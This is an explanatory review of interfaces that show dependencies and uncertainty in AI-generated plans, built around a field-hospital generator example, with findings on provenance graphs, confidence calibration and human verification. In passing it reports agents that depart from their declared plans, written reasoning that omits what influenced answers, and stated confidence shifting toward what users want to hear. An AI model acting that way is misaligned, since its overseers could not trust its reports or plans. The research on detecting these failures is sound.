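# Interfaces that show dependencies and uncertainty in AI-generated plans

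## What these interfaces show and how their success is measured

A plan is a set of steps for reaching a goal, along with the order or conditions for carrying them out. AI systems write plans for moving supplies, flying drones, running laboratory experiments and searching the web, and in many of these settings a person must decide whether to rely on the result. Some interfaces help with that decision by showing which steps, facts and sources depend on which others, highlighting the parts relevant to a question, and attaching confidence values, which are numbers or colours that indicate how likely a step or belief is to be right.

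### Where the plans come from

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It works from a formal description of the starting state, the goal, and the available actions, which lists each action's preconditions (what must hold before the action can happen) and effects. Hierarchical planners are similar, but they start from a task and break it into smaller tasks. One example is SHOP3, the planner behind the plan display in Friedman, Goldman and colleagues' *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020). To deliver a generator, such a planner might pick a method that splits the job into buying and transporting, then pick a method for transporting, and continue until only actions that someone can perform directly remain. If the chosen method turns out to be infeasible, the planner backtracks and tries another. Because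 the planner checks every precondition along the way, it contains the information about what each step needs, even if it doesn't display it.

Language models write plans as text. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes these plans as step-by-step instructions towards a goal, and in its experiments people followed the instructions themselves. A language model agent, a model with access to tools such as a web browser, can also carry out its own plan. In Magentic-UI, the agent system studied in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the user can edit the proposed plan before the agent starts. As the agent works, the screen fills with a trace, the record of its reasoning and actions. The text of such a plan may leave out facts that a step needs.

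### A generator for a field hospital

Suppose a field hospital needs a generator, and a planning system returns this:

1. Buy a generator from the supplier.
2. Take it to the hospital by road.
3. If the road is unusable, take it by ferry instead.

The plan draws on four sources. A source is where a belief comes from, such as a map, sensor, document or web page.

| Source | What the plan takes from it | Confidence value |
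| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's stock list | The supplier has a generator to sell | 0.95 |
| Road map | A road leads to the hospital | 0.9 |
| Bridge report | The bridge on that road can carry the truck | 0.6 |
| Ferry timetable | A ferry runs when the team needs it | 0.8 |

The purchase depends on the stock list. The plan can use either the road route, which depends on both the map and the bridge report, or the ferry route, which depends only on the timetable. If the bridge report's value of 0.6 is well calibrated, about six in ten reports like it are correct.

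Almost none of this appears in the numbered list. Step 2 depends on step 1, because it is useless unless there is a generator on the truck. A dependency is a relation in which one step or belief needs another step, belief or source in order to hold. Step 3 doesn't depend on step 2, since the ferry sails whether or not the road is open, and it comes later only because it is less preferred. The numbering doesn't distinguish between these two relations. The list also omits the sources, so a reader who hears that the bridge has closed must first remember, or guess, that step 2 assumed it was open.

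Anyone can follow the dependencies among three steps in their head, but it is hard to do so for a plan with forty steps or an agent's trace of several hundred lines. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with the worked solutions that language models write for mathematics problems. Each solution is a "wall of text", and to catch one bad intermediate step the reader has to parse several sentences and rebuild the flow of the reasoning. A dependency graph does part of that rebuilding in advance by showing steps, beliefs and sources as nodes and dependencies as arrows.

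### Reliability and relevance

A person looking at the generator plan may want to know whether it will work. This is a judgement of reliability, which depends on how good the sources are and how the plan combines them. The same person may instead have a narrower question, such as what a new report about the bridge changes or which steps involve the supplier. Answering that requires a judgement of relevance, which means picking out the parts of the plan that bear on the question. Friedman and colleagues list the two as separate questions that a reviewer might ask about a plan.

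A user can easily judge relevance well and reliability badly, or the reverse. A logistics officer might correctly start with the bridge report but believe it too readily. Another might rightly sense that the plan is shaky but spend an hour checking the stock list, which is the best of the four sources. Confidence values mainly help users judge reliability, and highlighting mainly helps them judge relevance, so an interface can improve one judgement without affecting the other. Most experiments ask participants for a single verdict on the whole output, which tests their judgement of reliability directly but their judgement of relevance only through its effect on that verdict. Zhou and colleagues come closer to testing relevance because they also asked participants to name the step that contained the error.

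### From explainable planning to agent displays

Research on explaining plans predates language model agents. *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues, 2017) traces the field's programme to a 2017 paper by Fox, Long and Magazzeni, which set out the questions a planning system should be able to answer: why it chose this action, why it did not choose another, why its choice was the best one, and why it might have to replan. Chakraborti and colleagues built a display for an assistant in an IBM meeting room. They complained that most earlier displays showed how the planner had searched for the plan, which can help a developer find a bug. Someone who has to approve the plan needs to see why it works, including what each action contributes and what information it uses up.

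In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a planning system should fit its explanation to what the person already believes about the task, much as a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. In the generator plan, a local driver who crossed the bridge this morning has little use for the bridge report's 0.6, but an official in the capital may need it more than anything else on the screen.

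Language model agents have, to some extent, brought back the kind of display that Chakraborti and colleagues criticized. A trace mostly records how the agent reached its result. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, the participants liked having summaries and screenshots but found the text long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. On a task about how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the participant and agent together got the answer wrong in ten of twelve completed attempts.

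AI safety researchers have another reason to want plans that people can inspect. In Eric Drexler's open agency model, separate AI systems propose, criticise and carry out plans, so a plan is a document that independent evaluators can compare with others and reject, whereas a single agent might keep its plan hidden. But inspection has limits. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

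### Measuring whether a display helps

In a typical experiment, researchers show each participant a mixture of outputs they know to be right or wrong and ask the participant to judge each one. Verification accuracy is the share of these judgments that are correct. It does not distinguish between accepting a wrong output (overreliance) and rejecting a right one (underreliance). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. They argue that accuracy alone cannot show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar point about language models and describes the usual remedy of measuring reliance on good and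 bad outputs separately.

The relation between these quantities is simple enough to write down. Let *s* be the share of plans in the test that are right, *H* the share of right plans that people accept, and *F* the share of wrong plans that people accept. Then

verification accuracy = *s* × *H* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *F*).

*F* is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − *H* is the rate of underreliance. The display can change *H* and *F*, while the experimenter chooses *s*.

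An example with invented numbers shows how much that choice can matter. Display A is smooth and reassuring, while display B makes its users look at the plan's weak points.

| | Display A | Display B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average user rating, out of 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Right plans that users accept | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong plans that users reject | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy when 80 of 100 plans are right | 78% | 76% |
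| Accuracy when 50 of 100 plans are right | 60% | 70% |

Users prefer display A by a wide margin, and when 80 plans in 100 are right, they also judge plans slightly more accurately with A than with B. But users of A accept 14 of the 20 wrong plans, while users of B accept 8, and the preference ratings don't show this difference. When the same displays are used with equal numbers of right and wrong plans, B's users are more accurate by ten percentage points. Accuracy is equal when three quarters of the plans are right.

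A person who accepts every plan without reading it scores 80% on the first test, higher than the score for either display.

Which display is better in practice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the first test, B's users reject eight more good plans than A's users do, but they also stop six more bad ones. If wrongly rejecting a plan leads to a phone call and wrongly accepting one leaves a field hospital without power, B is the better display, regardless of overall accuracy.

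Published tests differ considerably in their proportions of right and wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave each participant eight medical questions with AI answers, four right and four wrong, so accepting every answer would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues gave each participant nine wrong solutions and one right one, so rejecting every solution would score 90%, slightly more than the 85.6% that participants reached with the best interface, a graph. Their stronger evidence for the graph is that it helped participants name the faulty step, which they could not do simply by rejecting every solution. Participants found the step 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text. The study gives little evidence on whether the graph makes people too suspicious of correct reasoning, because each person saw only one correct solution.

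The proportion of cases in which the AI is right can also decide a comparison on real data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgement across ten datasets. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks any tie. The alternative did better by 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right and worse by 11.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, and the alternative did better overall in every dataset. If those two differences stayed the same in a test where the AI was wrong half the time, the usual arrangement would do better by about 0.7 points.

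Ratings of trust and satisfaction do not solve the problem. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026), by Fekete, Hu and colleagues, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action, and one can change without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a display that linked an AI's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. The display lowered people's trust in the language model, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the model's text. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) reports that ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people performed on actual decisions, and Balepur and colleagues found that people's preferences among plans are barely better than chance at indicating which plans help them. Ratings may even favour the wrong outputs.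 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people favour fluent, agreeable outputs that inspire confidence, even when those outputs make them less sceptical.

Time is a more useful measure, because people will stop verifying plans if verifying them takes longer than making them. An interface that halves the time without changing accuracy is an improvement. But people can also decide quickly because they didn't check, so time needs to be split the same way as accuracy. In a later study with twelve new participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked both to the trace. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one.

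The last common measure is the participant's own confidence, as distinct from the confidence values on the screen. Researchers usually ask for it after each verdict, on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher confidence is welcome when the verdict is correct, but when the verdict is wrong, it probably makes the person less likely to check again or ask a colleague. In that same study, overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and with so few participants the difference could easily be chance. Confidence rose most among people who had just accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8.

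## How the dependencies in a plan are recorded

A display can draw an arrow from the bridge report to the road delivery only if a program has recorded that the delivery depends on the report. A classical planner can log the dependency when it checks a precondition. A language model can list dependencies along with the plan it writes, or another program can infer them from the text afterwards. Each method is prone to different errors, and a single wrong arrow can make the display show the opposite of how a closed bridge affects the plan.

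### Logging dependencies during planning

Friedman and colleagues record dependencies while the planner runs. They had already changed SHOP3 to store causal links, which connect an action to the earlier actions that make it possible. They originally did this for plan repair, so that when something breaks, they can find the smallest part of the plan that needs replacing. To explain plans, they extended the links back to sources and to the planner's model of the task.

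In the generator plan, SHOP3 might evaluate driving the generator to the hospital, an action with three preconditions: the generator is on the truck, a road leads to the hospital, and the road can carry the truck.

1. The purchase puts a generator on the truck, so SHOP3 logs a link from the purchase to the drive.
2. The existence of the road is a fact in the starting state, with no action behind it. The program that assembled the planning problem has to attach the source, here the road map, and the link carries that label forward.
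3. The planner infers that the road can carry the truck, using a rule that a road is passable if its bridges are. SHOP3 has a built-in theorem prover for such rules, and the log traces the conclusion back through the rule to the bridge report.

SHOP3 also links each action to its definition in the planning model, but it doesn't record who wrote the definition. The graph has no nodes for inference rules, so if the rule about bridges is wrong, the graph will still show the bridge report supporting the drive, and a reviewer will see nothing to question except the report.

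A second program converts the log into PROV, a web standard for describing where information came from. Planned steps become activities, the people or machines that perform them become agents, and beliefs and sources become entities. PROV normally describes past events, but the planned steps may never happen. Friedman and colleagues add their own vocabulary for appraisals, such as a confidence of 0.8 in a map.

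The advantage of this method is that the arrows come from the computation that produced the plan. SHOP3 could not have included the drive without finding support for each of its preconditions. But SHOP3 checks only the preconditions that somebody wrote down. If the model's author forgot to include the ferry's two-tonne cargo limit, SHOP3 doesn't check the generator's weight, and the graph has no arrow for it.

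### Supporting sets and the test for necessity

Once the graph is built, the system finds what each node depends on. Its algorithm resembles those in truth maintenance systems, programs that track which conclusions depend on which assumptions. It traverses the graph backwards from the goals and gives each node *m* a collection *E*(*m*) of supporting sets, each of which is enough by itself to make *m* achievable.

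A source's only supporting set is the source itself. When a node needs all of its inputs, the algorithm takes one supporting set from each input, merges them, and repeats this for every combination. When any one input would do, it pools the inputs' supporting sets without merging them. For the generator plan this gives:

- *E*(purchase) = {{stock list}}
- *E*(road delivery) = {{stock list, road map, bridge report}}
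- *E*(ferry delivery) = {{stock list, timetable}}
- *E*(goal) = {{stock list, road map, bridge report}, {stock list, timetable}}

Now suppose a user wants to know what happens without certain sources, actors or steps. Call the removed items *N*. The system keeps only the supporting sets that contain no member of *N*:

*E*(*m*)/*N* = {*S* ∈ *E*(*m*) : *N* ∩ *S* = ∅}

If nothing survives, *m* has lost all its support, and *N* contains something that *m* needs.

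| Removed from the generator plan | Surviving supporting sets of the goal | Can the plan still work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge report | {stock list, timetable} | Yes |
| Timetable | {stock list, road map, bridge report} | Yes |
| Stock list | None | No |
| Bridge report and timetable | None | No |

Only the stock list is necessary by itself. In the last row, the goal can still be achieved if either the bridge report or the timetable is removed, but not if both are. Friedman and colleagues describe an empty result as meaning that at least one element of *N* is necessary, but here neither source is necessary by itself. To find out whether a particular source is necessary, a reviewer has to remove that source alone.

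Removing several things together is still useful, because sources can fail together. If the transport ministry publishes both the bridge report and the ferry timetable, and its website is a year out of date, the plan has no reliable way to deliver the generator. The system can show this only if the graph records the ministry as the origin of both documents; otherwise, the ferry looks like an independent backup.

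The system also uses these sets to find what the bridge report affects. It looks for every node with the report in at least one supporting set. In this plan, those nodes are the road delivery and the goal.

Friedman and colleagues report that looking up an answer takes constant time once the supporting sets exist. But the number of sets can grow quickly. If a plan has ten steps and each can rely on either of two separate sources, the goal has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 supporting sets. Friedman and colleagues also report that their algorithms scale easily to larger graphs, but they demonstrate them only on small plans.

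### What the display adds and what it leaves out

The demonstration plan is for a reconnaissance task in which a vehicle photographs a site and sends back high-resolution images. Either an aircraft or a ground rover can do this. The display shows the sources on the left, the goal on the right, and beliefs and actions in between. The sources include an elevation map and a terrain map.

When the user hovers over the action of taking an image, the display highlights every instance of it and fades whatever is unrelated. Colour shows confidence. With the elevation map at 0.80 and the terrain map at 0.20, the low value spreads along the rover's branch, while the goal takes the higher value from the aircraft's branch. (A step that needs several inputs gets the lowest of their values, and a step with alternatives gets the highest.)

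Refutation tests whether something in the plan is necessary. The user marks it as removed, and the display shows which later nodes have lost all support. The aircraft can still do the job without the terrain map, and the rover can do it without the aircraft, though with less confidence. Both branches fail without the ability to take images. An index beside the graph lists actors, sources, source types and action types, so a user can refute a whole category at once.

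In their 2020 paper, Friedman and colleagues assessed the system by judging which questions it could answer from lists of questions that reviewers ask. Of five questions from the explainable planning programme of Fox, Long and Magazzeni, they counted one as fully answered (why the planner chose an action), two as partly answered and two as out of scope. This assessment is useful for describing the system, but they did not test it on users, so there is no evidence from the paper that people would judge a plan more accurately with it.

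Both unanswered questions are about actions that are not in the plan. The graph contains only what the planner returned, so if SHOP3 rejected a helicopter for lack of a landing site, the graph shows neither the helicopter nor the need for a landing site. A reviewer who knows of a football pitch beside the hospital cannot see that it would have mattered.

*TGE-viz* (Gopalakrishnan and Kambhampati, 2019) shows the alternatives to a plan as well as the plan itself. It lays out every action and fact that a planning problem allows, placing connected ones close together, and then draws the chosen plan on top. A user can click on a fact to make it the next goal, and a planner finds a route to it. This works best when the problem has a loose structure. In a delivery problem, the cities separated into clear clusters, but in a cocktail-mixing problem, where nearly everything is a step or two from everything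 else, much of the drawing bunched together in the centre. Showing alternatives fills the main gap in Friedman and colleagues' graph, but *TGE-viz* has no way to show sources or confidence values, which were most of what that graph was for.

The other difficulty is size. Friedman and colleagues concede that their display can't show plans with hundreds of nodes intuitively unless it summarises or filters them. The timeline in *Actor-Focused Interactive Visualization for AI Planning* (Dias Cantareira, Canal and Borgo, 2022) has a row for each robot, merges neighbouring symbols when they get too crowded, and shows causal links only when the user hovers over an action. To show what an action is for, the tool also takes the state just after the action, removes the action's effects, and uses a planner to calculate how much longer each goal would then take. This can reveal something a causal link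 doesn't show, which is that an action sets a goal back, as when a robot drives away from the place where it has to work. The results are estimates because the tool gives the planner only a short time for each run.

### Graphs from language models

A language model does not have to check preconditions as SHOP3 does when it writes a plan, so there may be no log to convert. A developer can ask the model to state what each step depends on, but the model generates these dependencies as text, just as it generates the steps, and nothing guarantees that they match the steps.

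Omitting one dependency from the generator plan can hide a failure. Suppose the model records that the ferry delivery depends on the timetable but omits that it also requires an available generator. The goal's supporting sets become {stock list, road map, bridge report} and {timetable}, so no single source is necessary. If a user then refutes the stock list, the plan will still appear to work, even though the ferry would have no generator to carry.

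Suppose the model includes that dependency but adds a false one, making the ferry delivery depend on the road delivery because it comes next in the list. Every supporting set of the goal then contains the bridge report. A user who refutes the report will see the whole plan fail, even though the ferry is still running.

Extracting the graph afterwards lets a developer use any model's ordinary output, but the extraction can introduce errors by misinterpreting the text. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with the long reasoning traces that models write when solving mathematics and science problems or arguing a position. Their program splits a trace into steps of a sentence or less and labels each step's role, such as a plan, an assumption or a deduction. It then uses a language model to identify which earlier steps each one draws on and how,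 with fourteen types of link.

Human annotators draw the arrows consistently. Working independently on 31 traces, they reached an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best language model reached an agreement of 0.68 with the human annotation and an F1 score of 0.646. F1 combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the model finds. If the two kinds of error are equally common, this score means that about a third of the arrows the model draws are wrong and about a third of the correct ones are missing. The weakest model tested, GPT-5-mini, had an F1 score of 0.425.

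Lee and colleagues also report a much higher score of 0.869, obtained when one person corrected the program's output on 30 traces. They acknowledge that this method probably gives higher agreement than annotating from scratch, since reviewers may accept plausible arrows they would never have drawn. The lower score better indicates how closely the program matches an independent reader, though it somewhat understates the match because an arrow between the right steps counts as an error if its label is wrong. Newer models may well do better.

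Errors of this size are serious for refutation, which depends on whole chains of arrows. A program that finds each arrow with a probability of 0.65, and whose misses are independent, recovers an entire chain of five arrows only 12% of the time. With a probability of 0.87, it recovers the chain about half the time.

The extracted graphs are more dependable for broader questions. Lee and colleagues ran two different extractors on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition mathematics problems. In both sets of graphs, nearly 90% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, mostly because the model had abandoned that line of work or corrected itself. But the share of errors that led to a wrong answer was 7.0% in one set and 1.1% in the other, so a reviewer checking whether a particular mistake affected the final answer may get a different result from each extractor.

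Even a perfect extraction would describe only the text, which may not reflect what influenced the model. To compare the two, Lee and colleagues used a technique called Thought Anchors, which hides an earlier step from the model and measures how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. These measured dependencies predicted the arrows in the graph no better than a rule that linked each step to the ones just before it. The researchers also checked 30 of the strongest measured dependencies missing from the graph, and only about a quarter of these omissions were mistakes. The technique is noisy, and they could run it only on two mid-sized models, so the exact degree of mismatch is uncertain.

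A user checking whether a plan is sound needs the arrows that show logical dependencies, such as whether the road delivery fails if the bridge is closed, and doesn't need to know how the model arrived at the plan. But the graph can't show a user what the model would have proposed without the bridge report. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) accounts for this distinction in its design for an editable reasoning display. Removing a node from the screen doesn't change the model's computation, so the program has to assemble a new prompt without the removed material and run the model again. Even then, the deleted claim may remain in a summary or a later answer that the prompt still includes. The design also links each node to the passage it came from, so a user can at least check a suspicious arrow against the original words.

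### Whether the agent follows the displayed plan

A graph can represent a plan perfectly and still mislead its reader if the agent departs from the plan. Such departures are common in the systems researchers have studied. In most agent software, the plan is text in the prompt, and the model chooses each action based on both the plan and everything it has seen since.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix real software bugs. The standard instructions gave a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues scored each run on whether it included every phase, whether the phases first appeared in the right order, and whether the agent added phases of its own.

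The four models followed the plan differently. Devstral-small usually completed all the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models often skipped or reordered phases. When the researchers moved the reproduction test to after the patch, Devstral-small often still wrote it first.

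Departing from the plan sometimes helped. On some bugs, an agent following the standard plan failed because it wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept trying to satisfy it. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Overall, though, removing the plan reduced the number of problems agents solved, even for those that had followed it least. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates. The plan influences what the agent does but doesn't determine it, so a reviewer who approved a plan because it included a validation phase can't be sure the agent will carry out that phase.

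In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write their own plans and then carry them out. A run passed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. The pass rate ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software bugs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks.

On another set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to long plans much less often than short ones. It kept to 39% of its plans with four or five steps, 31% of those with six or seven, 10% of those with eight to ten, and 6% of anything longer. The agent may lose its way as plans get longer, but a constant risk of error at each step would produce much the same pattern. With a 19% chance of dropping or misplacing each step, it would keep to about 39% of plans with four or five steps, 15% of nine-step plans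 and 8% of twelve-step plans. In either case, the agent is least likely to follow long plans exactly, and those are the plans that most need a graph.

These percentages are rough. When two people independently judged 100 runs on simulated household tasks, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and the automatic checker agreed with them about as well. It is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a particular step.

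One remedy is to enforce the plan's order. Oota and colleagues built executors that read the plan and give the model one piece at a time, so the steps run in the order shown on the screen. This also improved results. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% when an executor broke the task into subgoals and assigned them in turn. (Another executor reached 92%, but it had more attempts because it ran several candidate plans and picked the best outcome.) Enforcing the order still doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the plan. With the subgoal executor, the models completed every step in only 30% to 41% of the household tasks before their budget ran out.

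The agent's own account of its work may omit such departures. Conklin and North point out that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. When that happens, the riskiest node may be missing from the dependency graph. If an agent buys the generator without opening the stock list, and its trace doesn't record that it skipped the check, no extractor can recover the missing step from the trace alone.

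An interface can partly avoid this problem by recording what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Liu and colleagues identified the phases in their study from the agent's commands, which showed which files it opened and edited and when it ran a test. On a sample of 320 actions, two human annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. The four phases are much coarser than the steps that Oota and colleagues tried to match, which probably explains most of the difference in agreement. A display can therefore report quite reliably that a coding agent never ran a test after its patch, but much less reliably whether it carried out step 7 of its plan.

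## Where confidence values come from and whether they predict failure

In the generator plan, the bridge report has a confidence value of 0.6. An interface can get this kind of value from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the model's own stated confidence, repeated attempts at the same step, a separate checking program, or a person who knows the source. These methods measure different things. In recent tests on agents, most of the values were too high, and many were little help in predicting which tasks would fail.

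### Five ways to get a value

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. A program can average the probabilities of the words in a step. It can also compute the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model had many likely ways to continue. This takes almost no extra computation, but many companies don't let outside developers see the probabilities. The values also depend on wording, not only meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that splits its probability among the three looks unsure, though it would give the same answer each time. The opposite error, looking sure of a step that will fail, is worse for a planner. Every word of "drive the generator over the bridge" can be highly probable even when the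 bridge is closed.

The simplest way to get a confidence value is to prompt the agent to add a number from 0 to 100 to each action. This works with any model and takes one extra line of text. The numbers tend to be high and round. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action is inclined to justify it. The number may also shift with what the user seems to want to hear.

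A program can instead generate the same step ten times and count how often the answers agree. If the model chooses the road in eight of the ten attempts, the road gets a confidence value of 0.8. This catches inconsistent guesses but misses any mistake the model makes every time. It also takes a lot of computation, since ten samples at each of forty steps means 400 generations. Comparing actions is harder than comparing answers, because two different database queries can return the same result, and the same query can return different results an hour apart. Some steps, such as ordering the generator, can't be repeated for comparison because each attempt would place another order.

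A developer can also train a separate checker on plans that succeeded and failed. CURE, a system for robots described by Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, works in three stages:

1. A small language model reads the instruction, the scene and the plan, and CURE takes the model's internal activations as its input.
2. One trained network estimates whether the instruction is ambiguous and how likely the plan is to succeed.
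3. Another network has learned to imitate a fixed random network on known tasks. It imitates badly on tasks unlike those, so the size of its error measures how unfamiliar the task is.

The training examples limit how accurate a checker like this can be. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CURE must be retrained for each set of tasks, and that its output doesn't match actual success rates without a further correction.

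Finally, people can rate the sources themselves, as Friedman and colleagues' graph allows. They use what they know about a source, such as its age, author and past mistakes, to give it a number, which a program can then carry along the graph to the steps. A local driver may know that the ministry inspects its bridges every five years, which no model would know unless somebody had written it down. But a single rating covers everything in the source, and a map can show roads correctly but give the wrong weight limits. A flood can also make the rating out of date overnight, and the rating can't reveal a mistake the planner makes with a good source. Lin and colleagues sort 120 papers into families of methods, none of which consists of people's ratings of sources, so there is little evidence on how well such ratings predict failure.

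### What the number is about

If an interface gives the road delivery a confidence value of 0.6, the user can't tell from the value alone what kind of uncertainty it reflects. The request may be unclear because the official who asked for the generator wrote "the hospital" in a town with two hospitals. The agent's information about the world may be out of date because the bridge report is three months old. Or the agent's own reasoning may be wrong because it miscalculated the weight of the loaded truck. The user should ask the official in the first case, phone someone near the bridge in the second, and recalculate the weight in the third.

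Lin and colleagues similarly match causes to responses. An ambiguous request calls for a question, missing knowledge calls for a search or a handover to someone else, and an unreliable tool calls for a second check. They add two causes particular to agents. Errors from earlier steps can build up, and the agent should replan or go back when they do. Several agents can also agree because they share a flaw, and their agreement should then count for less.

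CURE's formula shows how the information gets lost. With the settings Yin and colleagues used, the uncertainty *U* of a plan is

*U* = 1 − (1 − 0.6*A*) × *p* + 30*D*,

where *A* is the ambiguity of the request from 0 to 1, *p* is the expected chance of success, and *D* is the measure of unfamiliarity. Three invented plans get the same score for different reasons:

| Plan | *A* | *p* | *D* | *U* |
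| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous request, easy job | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Clear request, hard job | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Clear request, unfamiliar job | 0 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.64 |

An interface built on CURE could simply show *A*, *p* and *D* before the formula merges them.

CURE's merged score predicted success better than the alternatives. Yin and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the most confident plans are also the most successful and 0 when the two are unrelated. On kitchen tasks, where a robot moved objects between a counter and some bins, CURE reached 0.45. The planner's stated confidence reached 0.22, and KnowNo, an earlier method that uses the probability of the best option in a multiple-choice list, reached 0.34. On a simpler task with blocks and bowls, CURE reached 0.64, stated confidence 0.33 and KnowNo 0.30. The comparison with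 stated confidence somewhat favors CURE, because only CURE was trained on examples.

The most useful result may be that, in the kitchen, just asking a language model whether the instruction was ambiguous gave a correlation of 0.43, nearly as high as the full system's. Much of what the planner's stated confidence missed there was probably uncertainty about the request.

Matsnev tested whether rating the request separately from the action helps an agent ask for clarification at the right time. Before each action, the agent rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 (only one reading is possible) to 1 (critical details are missing), and had to ask if the rating was 0.5 or higher. It then stated its confidence in the action. The comparison agents could also ask, but they gave only one number. The tasks were online shopping and simulated household chores, and half were deliberately vague, such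 as "Put a mug somewhere". The five models tested were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B.

Matsnev reports that the separate number raised the F1 score for asking, which both needless and missed questions lower, by 73% on the household tasks. The average went from 0.39 to 0.68, which sounds impressive until one works out that an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67. The share of correct decisions about whether to ask is more informative:

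| | One number | One number, kept in memory | Separate number for the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| Shopping tasks | 32% | 29% | 49% |

These are averages over the five models. The household result is a modest but real improvement. On the shopping tasks, the new method did about as well as a coin toss, and the older ones did worse. The models also varied widely. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the vague requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 11%.

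It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the separate number. The new prompt also told the agent to be meticulous about open-ended details and required it to ask above the threshold, while the older prompts only said it should ask if the goal was ambiguous. A fairer test would give every agent the same encouragement to ask.

The new prompt may also lower the share of tasks that models complete. On a set of simulated websites, GPT-5.1 completed 32% of tasks with the simplest prompt and 19% with the new one. Matsnev thinks the extra questions use up reasoning that the task needs. Across all models and tasks, though, the completion rate fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be due to chance.

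### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence values are calibrated if they match how often steps turn out right, so that steps with a value of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. They have good discrimination if right steps tend to get higher values than wrong ones. Users need calibration to estimate how many steps will fail, and discrimination to judge which steps are most likely to fail.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort *N* steps into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its steps that were right:

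ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |*acc_b* − *conf_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of steps in bin *b*, *acc_b* is the share of those steps that were right, and *conf_b* is the average confidence across the bin. A perfect score is 0. ECE depends somewhat on the number of bins, so small differences in it mean little.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right step has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

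Here are two invented planners, each with 70 right steps out of 100:

| | Confidence value | Steps | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner A | 0.72 | 50 | 36 (72%) |
| Planner A | 0.68 | 50 | 34 (68%) |
| Planner B | 1.00 | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Planner B | 0.80 | 40 | 16 (40%) |

Planner A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.52. Planner B is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22, but its AUROC is 0.79. Suppose a user has time to check only the steps in the lower-confidence group. With planner A, the user checks 50 steps and finds 16 of the 30 errors, one more than expected from checking 50 steps at random. With planner B, the user checks 40 steps and finds 24 of the 30 errors.

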